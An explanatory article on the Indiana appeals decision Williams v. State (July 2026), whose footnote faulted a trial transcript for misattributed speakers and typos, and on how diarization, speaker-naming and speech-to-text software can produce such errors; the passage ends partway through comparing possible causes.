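# The Indiana trial transcript that credited words to the wrong speakers (Williams v. State, July 2026)

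## What is a trial transcript, and where does software enter its making?

On July 23, 2026, the Court of Appeals of Indiana decided *Williams v. State*, a drug case that had ended in a 40-year prison sentence. In a footnote, the court complained that the trial transcript credited a motion, an objection and a closing argument to the wrong people. The court inferred from these errors that generative AI "may have assisted" in preparing the transcript, but it named no tool in the footnote as reprinted in Simple Justice's *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* (2026).

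A trial transcript is the written, word-for-word record of what people said in the courtroom, and it names the speaker of each statement. A court reporter makes the transcript or oversees its making. Many reporters still take shorthand, but the title covers anyone who is responsible for the transcript, whatever equipment they use. That equipment now often includes speech-to-text software, which turns recorded speech into written words.

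### What stands on the page

Under Indiana Courts' *Appendix A. Standards for Preparation of Electronic Transcripts*, in force since 2022, the reporter must keep every word as spoken, including bad grammar, false starts and misstatements. If the judge orders testimony struck, it stays in the transcript along with the order. Dashes mark interruptions. Where nobody can make out the speech, the reporter may write "indiscernible" or "inaudible". The reporter also adds short notes in parentheses, in their own words, to record what a listener could not hear, such as a nod or the time the jury left the room.

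Each transcript page has numbered lines, normally at least 25, and each volume has at most 250 pages. Lawyers and judges cite the transcript by volume, page and line. The Indiana court's citation "Tr. Vol. II at 177:15" refers to line 15 of page 177 in the second volume. There, the transcript attributes an objection to the bailiff, the officer who keeps order in the courtroom, though the defendant, Williams, presumably made it.

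A transcript identifies speakers by full name at first and then by a fixed label in capitals. The judge is THE COURT. Lawyers are labeled by courtesy title and surname (MS. HALE, MR. ORTIZ), which doesn't show whether they are prosecuting or defending. There are also set labels for a witness, an interpreter and a criminal defendant, but none for a bailiff or for "the State", an appeals court's term for the prosecution as a party. A prosecutor's words belong under the prosecutor's surname.

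While a lawyer questions a witness, the transcript marks questions with Q and answers with A instead of naming the speakers. The reader has to work out who is asking from headings such as DIRECT EXAMINATION, for questions from the side that called the witness, and CROSS EXAMINATION, for questions from the other side. When a lawyer objects, the speaker labels return while the lawyers and the judge talk to one another.

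### Why an appeals court depends on it

Appeals judges review a trial from the record on appeal, without hearing the witnesses again. The record consists of the transcript, the exhibits and the papers that the parties filed. Judges use it to check, for example, whether the defense objected to a piece of evidence or what the prosecutor told the jury at the end. The appeal may be argued by a new lawyer who took over after the trial and who, as Simple Justice points out, has no way of knowing which parts of the transcript are accurate.

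A trial transcript is valuable partly because it is hard to replace. Indiana Courts' *Rule 31. Statement Of Evidence When No Transcript Is Available* lets a party write up the evidence from the best sources it can find, which may include the party's or the lawyer's recollection. The other side then has 15 days to respond. Few people could reconstruct several days of testimony this way, let alone agree on it with an opponent.

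In Indiana, the court reporter vouches for the transcript. Indiana Courts' *Court Reporters & Transcript Preparation* (2024) makes the reporter responsible for preparing the record for an appeal, at the expense of the party who appeals. When the transcript is finished, the reporter signs a certification that it is true and accurate. Under Indiana Courts' *Rule 28. Preparation Of Transcript By Court Reporter*, the reporter certifies that the transcript "is correct" and signs the last page of the last volume.

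The person who signs a transcript need not have typed it. Indiana Courts' *Rule 11. Duties Of Court Reporter* allows the reporter to hire outside transcribers or transcription services to do all or part of the work. It also sets a deadline of 45 days from the filing of the notice of appeal, half the time reporters had before July 2016. A tight deadline is an obvious reason to want a quick first draft, though nothing published about *Williams* shows that time pressure played a part in that case.

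### Transcripts that are not the trial transcript

Courts and lawyers handle several other documents that go by the same name, and news about AI transcription often concerns one of those.

A deposition is sworn questioning of a witness before trial, usually in a lawyer's office with no judge present, and it has its own transcript and its own rules. ABA Journal's *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition transcripts* (2026) reports that on December 4, 2026 the court held that state law does not require certified court reporters to prepare deposition transcripts, which opens the way to more use of AI. The ruling leaves open who may prepare trial transcripts in Texas or Indiana. But when a lawyer reads part of a deposition aloud at trial, the Indiana standards call for the reporter to put those questions and answers in quotation marks, and any mistake in that part of the deposition transcript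 carries over into the trial transcript.

A police interview transcript, by contrast, records a conversation that took place before the trial. Somebody writes it from a recording, and one side offers it as evidence. *The use of transcripts in the criminal courts*, the linguist Harrington's written evidence to a House of Lords committee, describes research on using speech recognition to transcribe police interviews with suspects. A suspect's words can determine whether the police had to stop the interview and get a lawyer, and *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* (Patrice, 2026) describes a case in which an AI error nearly changed the answer to such a question. If an interview transcript is wrong, the lawyers can play the recording and argue about it before the trial judge, whereas an error in the trial transcript is discovered only after the trial, if at all.

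Finally, anyone with a recording can make an unofficial transcript. Indiana Courts' *Rule 74. Recording Proceedings; Transcripts; Audio Recordings* lets a party ask in writing for a copy of the courtroom audio, and a law firm could run that audio through a speech-to-text program. The text might help the firm prepare an argument, but it would be uncertified and would not automatically become part of the record on appeal.

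The standing of some transcripts is less settled. In January 2026 a member of the British parliament asked whether AI-generated transcripts would have the same evidential status in appeals as transcripts made by people. In *Criminal Proceedings*, the minister Sackman (2026) answered that the courts service was running a pilot on how automated transcription could assist judges.

### Three ways of making the record

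*Making the Verbatim Court Record* (2007), an NACM guide for court administrators, covers stenography, voice writing, and audio or video recording. Courts still use all three, and each involves software at a different stage.

In stenography, the reporter types on a small machine, pressing several keys at once so that one stroke stands for a syllable, a word or a stock phrase. A computer program uses the reporter's own dictionary to turn the strokes into English and needs no audio. The reporter also enters a code each time the speaker changes, so a person watching the room chooses every speaker label.

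A voice writer also sits in the courtroom, but speaks instead of typing. The reporter repeats everything into a mask that muffles the sound, adding who is talking, and speech-to-text software produces the draft. The speech is easy to transcribe because it comes from a single practiced voice, through a microphone a few centimeters away. The software may well get a word wrong, but it doesn't have to tell the judge from the prosecutor because the reporter has already identified the speaker.

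When a trial is audio recorded, someone transcribes the recording later, perhaps weeks later. For most of the method's history, that person was a typist with headphones. A typist who was not in the courtroom has to identify the speakers from their voices, what they say, and any notes that court staff took. In Texas, *Rule 13.2. Additional Duties of Court Recorder* requires a log of each speaker's name and the time of each event.

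In January 2023, the Indiana Supreme Court proposed to require audio recording and prohibit shorthand and stenography. Court reporters protested, and the final rule kept both methods legal as long as the court also makes an audio recording, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices require audio recordings of hearings but still allow shorthand, stenography*. Since January 1, 2024, every Indiana trial should therefore have a recording that someone could check the transcript against. The magazine's *'Blindsided'* reports that the state does not license court reporters and that nobody knows how many there are.

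Practice elsewhere varies. Federal judges with life tenure all have stenographic reporters. California long forbade electronic recording in most cases, until its Supreme Court ruled in August 2026 that courts must allow it when no certified reporter is available (CalMatters, *No court reporter?*, 2026). Each move toward recording adds to the courtroom audio that a person or program must transcribe.

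### What the software does and what is left to the reporter

Software does the most when a transcript is made from recorded audio. Speech-to-text produces the words. Diarization divides the recording by voice into "speaker 1", "speaker 2" and so on, without identifying them. Speaker naming then matches each voice to a person or role, so that "speaker 1" becomes THE COURT. A program or a person can do the naming. These steps can fail independently, so a transcript can have the right words but divide the voices poorly, or divide the voices well but give them the wrong names.

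When most people talk about generative AI, they don't mean speech-to-text or diarization. *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log about the Indiana footnote, grants that the underlying models are technically similar to those in chatbots, but objects that transcription does not use them to compose text.

How the court records the trial affects how much guessing is left about who is speaking. Indiana Courts' *TR 74 Recording Equipment Guidance* (2024) advises courts to use equipment with several audio channels to isolate voices. It describes a four-channel layout, with one channel for the bench and the jury, and one each for the witness, the defendant and the plaintiff (in a criminal trial, the prosecution's side). In such a recording, the channel alone greatly narrows down who is speaking. It no longer helps if the court mixes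 everything into one track or a lawyer moves to someone else's microphone.

The reporter or transcriber then has to correct the draft. Names must be checked because the software may misspell them. Someone must also add notes about gestures and about when the jury enters and leaves, format the questions and answers, and insert headings. Most importantly, someone must listen to the recording while reading the draft to confirm who is speaking. A reporter in the courtroom can ask, but a transcriber working from an audio file cannot. *Making the Record*, a National Court Reporters Association booklet for lawyers, urges them to tell the reporter who they are and whom they represent, or risk being listed as an unidentified speaker.

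Transcription companies describe a similar division of labor. In eScribers' *Courtroom Transcription in the Age of AI*, software produces a rough draft, which an experienced human transcriber verifies and certifies. In Prevail's *The Attribution Error an Indiana Judge Flagged*, a program tentatively labels each speaker during the hearing, staff correct the labels live when people share a room or a microphone, and editors later compare the text with the recording word for word. Both accounts are advertising and describe how the firms say the work should run, which may differ from what happens in a county court with one busy reporter.

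An invented example shows the purpose of the listening. Two men are on trial together. Mr. Ortiz represents the first and Mr. Lane the second. Ms. Hale, the prosecutor, is asking a witness about a car.

| Words spoken | Who said them | Label in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Did the neighbor tell you whose car it was? | Ms. Hale | Q |
| Objection, hearsay. | Mr. Ortiz | MR. LANE |
| Overruled. You may answer. | The judge | THE COURT |
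| She said it was his. | The witness | A |
| No further questions. | Ms. Hale | MS. HALE |

All 23 words are correct, so a spelling check or a count of wrong words would not reveal an error. The page still contains a misattribution, meaning it credits words to someone who did not say them. The record shows that Mr. Lane objected and Mr. Ortiz sat silent, which may affect what each man can argue on appeal. If the label had read THE BAILIFF, as one did in *Williams*, a careful reader would have noticed, because bailiffs do not make objections. But a defense lawyer objecting to hearsay looks normal, so someone would have to check the recording or remember the moment to find this error.

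## What did the Indiana court find wrong with the transcript?

The appeals judges in *Williams* were reviewing a conviction for a fatal drug sale when they found that the transcript credited words to the wrong speakers. They also found incorrect words and names, though some later coverage didn't mention these errors.

### The case

The appellant is almost certainly Rashaan Williams. A jury in Marion County, which includes Indianapolis, convicted him in the fall of 2025. The surname, type of crime, 40-year sentence and trial judge all match.

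The Indiana Lawyer's *Marion County jury convicts man of dealing narcotics to woman* describes the evidence from the three-day trial. On July 14, 2023, a deputy coroner went to an apartment where Shylis Garrett lay dead. Messages on her phone showed that she had asked Williams for substances such as Xanax and Adderall, and there was a money transaction between them the day before. The coroner's office attributed her death to a combination of five drugs, including fentanyl. Prosecutors said she did not know she was taking fentanyl.

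Williams was charged with dealing in a controlled substance resulting in death, a level 1 felony, Indiana's most serious class of crime after murder. He faced 20 to 40 years in prison. Judge Jeffrey Marchal of the Marion Superior Court sentenced him to 40, as The Indiana Lawyer's *Man sentenced to 40 years in prison for selling narcotics to woman* reports.

Simple Justice and Language Log both reprint most of the footnote, but neither gives the case number, the grounds for Williams's appeal or the formal outcome. Simple Justice reports that the court did not think the errors were bad enough to impede its review.

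### Eleven places in two volumes

The court began with a concession. It quoted a 2001 decision of the Indiana Supreme Court, *Ben-Yisrayl v. State*, to the effect that trial records "are rarely if ever perfect", and then called this transcript "far from the best". Its complaints fall into five groups:

| Error | Volume, page and line | Whose words, according to the court |
|---|---|---|
| Typos that change the meaning of testimony, a question or an objection | II, 137:18, 144:10 and 147:10; III, 6:13 | Not in dispute |
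| Wrong names for witnesses and trial lawyers | II, 220:5; III, 142:15–20, 143:15 and 162:4–5 | Not in dispute |
| A motion under the trial court's label | II, 107–08 | "presumably" the State's |
| An objection under the bailiff's label | II, 177:15 | "presumably" Williams's |
| A closing argument under the trial court's label | III, 228:1 | The State's |

That makes eleven places, six in the second volume and five in the third. They are too far apart to come from one bad stretch of audio or one careless hour. Because Indiana caps a volume at 250 pages, the first and last may be about 370 pages apart. The court introduced the typos with "see, e.g.," which lawyers use to mark examples from a longer list, so eleven is a minimum and the footnote can't be used to calculate an error rate.

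The typos may be the most serious problem, since a missing "not" could reverse an answer. They are also the hardest to judge without the transcript, because the court cited them only by page and line and did not quote the wrong words.

The court wrote only that names were "reported incorrectly", which could cover both misspelled witness names and lawyers' words that appeared under a colleague's name. Because a lawyer's surname serves as the speaker label, a wrong one can credit a whole objection to someone else.

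Because three speaker labels were wrong, the court had to work out who was speaking. The transcript credited a motion to the judge, but a motion is a request for a ruling, so the words must have come from a lawyer. The court wrote that this was "presumably" the prosecutor and that the objection was "presumably" Williams's, meaning that his lawyer made it.

The court dropped that word for the closing argument. It did not explain why, though the content is a likely reason. A motion or an objection can be a few words long and come from either side, but only the prosecution would urge the jury to convict. This was probably also the largest of the three errors by word count, because a speaker label covers everything said until the next label. If the prosecutor spoke for half an hour without interruption, one wrong label attributed the entire argument for conviction to the judge.

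All three of these errors attribute a lawyer's words to the judge or the bailiff, neither of whom takes a side. The footnote lists no instance in which the transcript swapped the prosecutor and the defense lawyer. There may have been none, or they may have looked as normal on the page as the swap of Mr. Ortiz and Mr. Lane.

### What the court made of the errors

The court wrote that, from "the types of errors reviewed", "it appears" that generative AI "may have assisted" with the transcript. The court gave no basis for this other than the errors. The text that Simple Justice and Language Log reprint doesn't mention an admission by the court reporter, an invoice or a computer file. Language Log guesses that the reporter failed to correct a speech-to-text draft.

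The court called AI a potentially "productive tool for many professionals" and did not condemn its use, but it made whoever uses it responsible for proofreading. Prevail also quotes the court as saying that "this court relies on transcripts being true and accurate representations" of what took place. That is nearly the wording of the reporter's certification, so the criticism would still apply even if the court guessed wrong about the software.

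Simple Justice, a criminal defense blog, thought this far too gentle and complained that the court had praised AI with a warning attached. The mildness is less surprising given that Indiana's courts were using AI to prepare transcripts themselves. Indiana Court Times (2025), the court system's magazine, describes a two-year pilot that the state Supreme Court authorized for certain mental health cases. After the initial hearing, staff run the speech-to-text output through an AI system from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and within minutes have a transcript that lawyers can use on appeal.

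The pilot began on September 1, 2024, and was scheduled to still be running when the court decided *Williams*. In its first six months it took in seven expedited cases. The Court of Appeals issued its opinions an average of 30.85 days after the notice of appeal, compared with 143.3 days for Marion County's mental health appeals in 2023. Seven cases is a small sample, and the expedited handling presumably explains part of the difference. But the Court of Appeals had already decided cases using transcripts that a generative model had helped make with official approval.

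Nothing connects the pilot to the transcript in *Williams*, a criminal case outside the pilot's scope. The court's phrase "may have assisted" would also be odd if the transcript came from a program that the state's highest court had ordered.

### Who wrote the decision

Judge Paul Felix of the Court of Appeals wrote the opinion, as 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* reports. Language Log attributes it to Jeffrey L. Marchal, but Marchal is the trial judge who sentenced Williams, and a judge does not decide an appeal from his own judgment.

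The layout of Indiana's appellate decisions probably explains the mix-up. The first page of *Christain Z. Wall v. State of Indiana* (Felix, 2026), a murder appeal from thirteen days earlier, lists the trial judge, "The Honorable Michael A. Christofeno", before the line "Opinion by Judge Felix". Someone who skimmed the first page of *Williams* for a judge's name would have seen Marchal's first.

A blog post about the transcript's misattributions credited the footnote to Marchal, but Felix wrote it. Marchal appears to be the judge to whom the transcript attributed the prosecutor's closing argument. The mistake affects how to read the footnote, because Marchal could have written from memory whether he had made a motion in his own courtroom. Felix had not been there, so he could honestly write only "presumably" about two of the three labels.

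### A footnote in a memorandum decision

The Court of Appeals of Indiana decided *Williams* in a memorandum decision, a form it uses for appeals it can decide without making or clarifying law. The decision binds only the parties, unlike the court's published opinions, which trial courts across the state must follow in later cases. Under the state's appellate rules, lawyers may cite a memorandum decision issued since the start of 2023 for its persuasive value, but judges are free to ignore it.

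The court's remarks about AI would have little binding force even in a published opinion. If the court could review the case despite the errors, the outcome did not depend on what caused them, and lawyers treat such side remarks as commentary. *Williams* creates no new legal duty for Indiana court reporters, who already had to certify a correct transcript.

The same court had been more emphatic about a different AI problem a year earlier. In *Williams v. Kirch*, a small-claims appeal decided on August 18, 2025, Vaidik (2025) warned lawyers and people without lawyers that generative AI can produce citations to nonexistent legal authorities. The warning has its own headed section in the published opinion and also appears in the opening summary. The two cases are easy to confuse because both carry the name Williams and contain a caution about AI. The appellant in the 2025 case was Kurt Williams,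 who was contesting a judgment and an order to pay attorney's fees.

### From footnote to headline

Few people outside a case read a memorandum decision or its footnotes. This one drew wider attention because Rob Freund, a lawyer, posted about it on X. 404 Media, a technology news site, covered the story and credited him. The court had issued the decision on a Thursday, and by Saturday, July 25, readers were commenting on Language Log's post, which cites both Freund and 404 Media. Simple Justice and Prevail also published commentary.

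404 Media attributed the errors to AI with more certainty than the court did. Felix wrote that AI may have assisted, but the article begins with a judge who "caught a court reporter making AI-generated errors". Its headline also presents the AI-generated errors as something the judge had stated, though the line beneath it adds the word "likely". 404 Media reads the footnote as a warning to court reporters everywhere, which is hard to reconcile with Simple Justice's complaint that the court treated AI too leniently. Both are reacting to the same few sentences, which contain a warning but no penalty.

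Prevail, which sells transcription services, narrowed the story differently, writing in its post that the errors were about who said something and not about what was said. That fits the three wrong labels, the problem Prevail's product addresses, but it leaves out the typos that changed the meaning of testimony.

Several accounts also contain errors about the people involved. 404 Media describes the victim as a man, but the local reports, which give Garrett's name, describe a woman. The Indiana Lawyer's article on the sentencing says the coroner's office explained the cause of "Williams' death", although Williams was alive at the sentencing. Mistakes like these can happen in different ways, so a wrong name is weak evidence of any particular cause.

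The case is less well documented than the number of articles may suggest. Language Log, Simple Justice and Prevail all comment on the same footnote, and none of them adds an interview with the court reporter, a comparison with the courtroom audio or a page of the transcript.

### What has happened since

As of early December 2026, there are no public reports of a corrected transcript, a petition asking the Indiana Supreme Court to take the case, or a rehearing, in which the same appeals judges would reconsider their decision.

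The lack of news about the Supreme Court means little so far, because that court can take months to act on a petition. *Indiana Appellate Transfer Action* (2026), the Indiana Supreme Court's weekly list of decisions on petitions for its review, includes two criminal appeals that the court agreed to hear on August 27, 2026. The Court of Appeals had decided them about four months earlier, on April 13 and April 29. At that pace, an answer to a petition in *Williams* would come in late November or early December at the soonest. Most petitions fail anyway, and the court turned down 12 of the 15 cases on that week's list.

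There is no sign of any action against the court reporter either. In the footnote as reprinted, the court does not name the reporter, order an explanation or refer the matter to anyone. If an outside transcriber did the work, the person who certified the transcript may not have made the mistakes.

Indiana's courts sometimes punish court reporters. The Indiana Supreme Court's *Published Order Finding Court Reporter Regina Gillum in Contempt and Imposing Sanctions* (2023) arose from a murder case in Allen County. The defendant had requested the transcript on January 24, 2023. In June the court granted the reporter's third request for more time, and on July 11 it gave her three days to file the whole transcript and a report explaining the delay. It later held her in contempt for failing to deliver the transcript on time despite direct orders. A court can establish lateness from its own calendar,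 but to punish the reporter in *Williams* for inaccuracy, it would first have to compare the transcript with the recording and find out how the errors got in.

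## How does software credit words to the wrong person, and did it do so here?

The three misattributions in *Williams* look alike in the transcript but may have different causes. Software can put a statement under the wrong name when it divides the recording by speaker (diarization), names the speakers, or matches words to voices. A person preparing the transcript can make the same mistake.

### From a recording to separate voices

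Diarization starts by detecting speech. The program marks each fraction of a second of the recording as speech or as something else, such as silence, a cough or a scraping chair. It can miss a short or quiet remark. The words may still reach the transcript, because speech-to-text runs separately, but the program won't have matched them to a voice.

The program then cuts the speech into segments that should each contain one person's voice. Older systems use a separate component to look for the moments when the voice changes. *VBx for End-to-End Neural and Clustering-based Diarization* (Pálka, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer design, which the open-source toolkit pyannote also follows. A neural network examines short, overlapping windows of the recording, 8 or 16 seconds long in the paper's tests, and marks who is talking at each instant. It can separate up to four people per window,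 with at most two talking at once. Its labels apply only within a window, so "speaker 1" in one window and "speaker 1" in the next may be different people.

To connect the windows, a second network turns each person's speech into a voice profile, a list of numbers that engineers call an embedding. *Slots Are Not Speakers* (Menon, Nethil and Manohar, 2026) uses profiles of 192 numbers. No single number stands for pitch or accent. The network is trained to produce similar profiles for recordings of the same person and different profiles for different people, and this also works for voices that were not in the training data.

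The program then groups similar profiles. It often compares two profiles by cosine similarity, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow in space. The program multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. A score of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means that the profiles have little in common. In the pyannote method that Pálka and colleagues set out to improve, the program repeatedly merges the two groups whose average profiles are most alike. After the last merge, it dissolves every group below a minimum size and moves the members to the nearest large group.

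Groups must meet a minimum size because short segments produce stray groups. In one recording that Pálka and colleagues plot, five people spoke but the software produced six groups, and the sixth consisted almost entirely of very short segments. Merging such a group into a larger one often fixes the error. But the same rule applies to a real person who said little, so a juror who answers one question may be given a lawyer's speaker number.

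Finally, the overlapping windows vote on who was talking at each instant, and the program joins the results into a timeline of numbered speakers.

### A two-second objection joins the wrong group

Suppose that software drafted the invented page on which Mr. Ortiz's hearsay objection appeared under Mr. Lane's name. Both men questioned witnesses earlier that day, so each has a group with several minutes of speech. The program compares two new clips of Mr. Ortiz with the average profile of each group. These scores are invented:

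| Group | 20 seconds of Mr. Ortiz's questioning | His two-second objection |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Ortiz | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Mr. Lane | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| The judge | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Ms. Hale | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| The witness | 0.12 | 0.15 |

With 20 seconds of speech, the program assigns Mr. Ortiz's words to the correct group by a wide margin. His objection contains only a few different sounds. He also raised his voice, stood next to Mr. Lane's microphone and started just before Ms. Hale finished. All of this alters the profile, so Mr. Lane's group scores 0.05 higher and the program chooses it. Unless the program also reports how close the scores were, a reader of the draft can't tell that the speaker of the objection is less certain than the speaker of an hour of testimony.

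Engineers have added safeguards, but several of them would fail on this objection. Pálka and colleagues leave short segments out of the grouping, with cut-offs between 1.6 and 4 seconds, and assign them afterwards. This makes the groups cleaner, but the objection's profile stays as weak as before. They also require people who talk within the same window to be put in different groups. That doesn't help in the example, because Mr. Lane was silent during those few seconds. If he had spoken, his own speech would have been assigned to his group, and the objection would have gone to its second-best match, which is the correct one.

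A minimum score has a different drawback. Menon and colleagues accept a match to a known speaker only at 0.60 or above, so neither man would qualify. Their program treats unmatched speech as possibly coming from a new person, but it creates a new label only after 15 seconds of speech or more than ten separate stretches. A lone objection meets neither condition, so it keeps whatever label its output channel already had.

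### Why a courtroom is difficult

*SoulX-Transcriber* (2026) lists similar voices, rapid changes of speaker and overlapping speech as the main obstacles to transcribing several people. A contested trial can produce all three within a few seconds.

Short turns are hard to credit to the right speaker because a brief clip contains little that is distinctive about a voice. In *Short utterance compensation in speaker verification* (2018), cutting the clips in a voice-matching test from 3.59 to 2.05 seconds raised the error rate from 8.72 to 12.8 percent. Those models are old, but *DAME* (Jung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still describes short clips as a weak point. Many legally important statements in a trial, including "Objection", "Sustained" and "No, sir", take less than two seconds to say.

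When two people talk at once, their voices mix in the profile. Pálka and colleagues build profiles from passages with a single voice where they can, but someone who only interrupts has no such passages. *Dissecting the Segmentation Model of End-to-End Diarization with Vector Clustering* (2025) describes an older grouping method that assigns each instant of speech to one group, so it cannot record two people speaking at once. Newer methods can, but overlap still makes them less accurate. In *Speech Language Models for Full-Meeting Speaker Diarization* (2026), the diarization error rate for whole meetings was about twice the rate for passages with one speaker.

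A distant microphone picks up more echo and noise along with the voice. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VIBEVOICE-ASR Technical Report*, tested Microsoft's VibeVoice-ASR on English meetings, with headset microphones and with a single distant one. The word error rate rose from 18.81 percent with headsets to 24.65 percent with the distant microphone, and the diarization error rate rose from 11.92 to 13.43 percent. For that system, at least, distance increased errors in the words more than errors in the speaker labels.

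A shared microphone mainly causes errors when software or a typist identifies speakers by audio channel. Diarization by voice, which separates speakers by how they sound, avoids this problem but has trouble with people who sound alike. Two lawyers of the same age, sex and regional accent may have more similar voice profiles than one lawyer speaking calmly and then shouting.

Software can also credit words to the wrong person when too many people speak. Some programs that label speech live have a fixed number of slots for speakers. Menon and colleagues studied a program with four slots. When a fifth person speaks, it still detects the speech but reuses the slot of someone who has stopped talking. In an earnings call with 13 speakers, one slot carried five people for more than 68 minutes. In four Indian Supreme Court hearings, where between 5 and 23 people spoke, the program reported four speakers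 every time. If someone has already named a slot THE COURT, a lawyer's words can later appear under that name.

### From a number to a name

At this point one program has produced words with times, and another has produced numbered voices with times. *DiarizationLM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical way to join them. Each word goes to the voice whose segment it overlaps for longest, and a word that overlaps no segment goes to the voice nearest in time. If speech detection missed an objection, the words of the objection would therefore go to whoever spoke just before or after it.

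A small timing error can credit a word to the wrong speaker. Suppose Ms. Hale's question ends at 10.0 seconds and Mr. Ortiz starts speaking at 10.1. If speech-to-text places his "Objection" between 9.7 and 10.2 seconds, the word overlaps her segment for 0.3 seconds and his for 0.1, so the software makes it the last word of her question. Modern speech-to-text models are prone to this error because they seldom give precise word times, as *Speaker Attributed Automatic Speech Recognition Using Speech Aware LLMS* (2026) points out.

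The method in *From Who Said What to Who They Are* (2025) treats unmatched words more cautiously. It labels them "Unknown", transcribes the passage again, and keeps them only if the two versions nearly agree. This may lose a few real words, but a proofreader will notice "Unknown" at once and could easily miss a wrong label taken from neighboring speech.

Next, a person can name each numbered speaker by listening to a sample of the voice, or a language model can do it from the text. *Identifying Speakers in Dialogue Transcripts* (2024) defines the task as matching each numbered speaker to a name that appears in the transcript. This can be difficult because people mostly say each other's names rather than their own. When the judge asks, "Mr. Ortiz, your response?", the name appears in the judge's turn but belongs to the person who speaks next.

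The result also depends on how much text the model receives. For its Vietnamese voice dataset, *VieSpeaker* (2026) gives a language model at most the first seven segments of each voice and tells it to assign a name only on explicit evidence, such as an introduction or a direct address. A lawyer's first seven segments in court might all be versions of "Yes, Your Honor", which don't identify the lawyer.

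Software can name speakers more easily at city council meetings than at trials, because members of the public almost always have to state their names before they speak. Trial lawyers usually introduce themselves once, at the start, and a bailiff may never do so. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, used a language model to name the speakers at more than 25,000 council meetings. In a sample that people checked by hand, the surnames matched 74 percent of the time when both the model and the checkers had found a name. Most mismatches came from attaching a name to the wrong voice rather than inventing one.

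A single naming error can misattribute far more words than a single grouping error. If someone wrongly identifies speaker 3 as the judge, the transcript credits everything under that number to the judge. The risk grows when the court records a long trial in several files, because "speaker 1" may be a different person in each file, even if the labels within each one are accurate. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) therefore scores systems on whether each person keeps one identity across recordings.

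Some systems finish by having a language model reassign words that make no sense coming from the labeled speaker. The results depend heavily on whether the model was trained for this task. In the two-person phone calls that Wang and colleagues used, 5.32 percent of words had the wrong speaker before this step. A Google model trained for the task cut that to 2.37 percent, but the same model without the training raised it to 11.96 percent and often left out large parts of the conversation. Training helps less in meetings with more people. A newer model, based on Google's Gemma 4, reduced wrong labels in one set of meetings only from 15.68 to 14.89 percent.

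Wang and colleagues also copy the model's speaker labels back onto the original words, so the clean-up can't change the wording. A reporter who pastes a draft into a chatbot and asks for a tidy version doesn't have that safeguard.

### One network for words and speakers

Many systems now combine these steps. VibeVoice-ASR takes up to 60 minutes of audio at once and produces a single stream of speaker numbers, times and words. Its core language model generates each piece of the stream from the audio and from the text it has already produced. *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report* (Tu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that does this while people are still talking.

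Software that combines the steps doesn't need to match words to voices by time, and it can use the words themselves to help label the speakers. For example, "Overruled" right after "Objection" probably comes from a different person, even if the two voices sound alike. *HINTT Submission to the 2nd MLC-SLM Challenge* (2026), which compares VibeVoice-ASR with a chain of separate programs, lists this use of context as an advantage of the combined approach.

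The combined systems also make errors of their own. Peng and colleagues warn that because VibeVoice-ASR writes one stream, it tends to transcribe only the dominant speaker when people talk at once. An objection made during a louder answer could therefore be missing from the transcript. The HINTT comparison found that VibeVoice-ASR also got stuck repeating the same text much more often than the speech-to-text program Qwen3-ASR.

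A day in court lasts far longer than 60 minutes, so someone would have to split the audio and link the speakers across the pieces. *A Unified Speech LLM for Diarization and Speech Recognition in Multilingual Conversations* (2025) reports that a model that labels each piece on its own often assigns the wrong speakers in later turns, and that these errors spread through the conversation. The paper proposes bringing back a conventional diarization program that covers the whole recording.

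A system can transcribe words accurately and still assign them to the wrong speakers. In recordings of online Spanish lessons, *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026) found that Muse, which had the lowest estimated word error rate, also had the highest diarization error rate of the three systems compared on speaker labels. Whisper, a popular speech-to-text model from OpenAI, doesn't label speakers, so if a reporter's draft came from Whisper, another program or a person must have added the names.

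### Is any of this generative AI?

Language Log objects to the court's term because transcription software doesn't compose text. The post compares the usage to treating "tilling", "sowing" and "harvesting" as interchangeable words for farming.

In a comment on July 28, 2026, a reader called Kakurady replied that several popular speech-to-text models use the same "transformer" technique as large language models and come from the same organizations. Kakurady added that some transcription products contain a language model, that some generative models accept audio directly, and that the court reporter might also have used an AI assistant to revise the transcript. Kakurady did not know which software was involved and called all this speculation.

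Both positions describe real products. Martin and Venugopal's system for council meetings uses Whisper to transcribe the words, pyannote to tell the voices apart and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to name the speakers. Language Log's objection applies to Whisper and pyannote but not to Gemini. It doesn't apply to VibeVoice-ASR, since Peng and colleagues themselves call transcription with it a "generation task". Even the chain of separate programs in *HINTT Submission to the 2nd MLC-SLM Challenge* includes a general-purpose language model, Qwen3.6-27B. The objection is out of date as a general statement about transcription in 2026, though it may still be right about whatever produced the *Williams* transcript.

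The term matters for tracing an error because a generative program can make up a sentence, which a program that only groups voices can't do. Peng and colleagues saw Google's Gemini models occasionally produce invented content from long recordings. They trained VibeVoice-ASR to tag silence and noise so that it would not fill them with words.

The Indiana footnote lists no looping text or sentences that nobody spoke. Wrong speaker labels, wrong names and typos can come from generative software, older speech-to-text or a typist. The listed errors therefore give no reason to suspect generative AI in particular, though the court may have had other reasons.

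### Which causes fit the errors in *Williams*?

The errors could have come from diarization, speaker naming or a language model's clean-up in a software draft, or from a hurried typist who used no such software.

| Possible cause | Motion under the judge's label | Objection under the bailiff's label | Closing argument under the judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diarization | Possible | Good fit | Possible if two people shared a number |
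| Speaker naming | Possible | Possible | Good fit |
| Language-model clean-up | Poor fit | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| Hurried typist | Good fit | Possible | Good fit |

The objection is the best candidate for a diarization error because objections are usually short. But diarization labels voices only by number, so a person or program must have decided that one of the voices was the bailiff's. A group of stray short segments, like the sixth speaker in the recording that Pálka and colleagues plot, would be easy to misname. Bailiffs and objecting lawyers both speak only a few words at a time. If "All rise" and the objection fell into the same group, naming that group from "All rise" would also have credited the objection to the bailiff. A program that reassigns the segments in small groups to other speakers is more likely to make the opposite error and credit the bailiff's few words to someone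 else.

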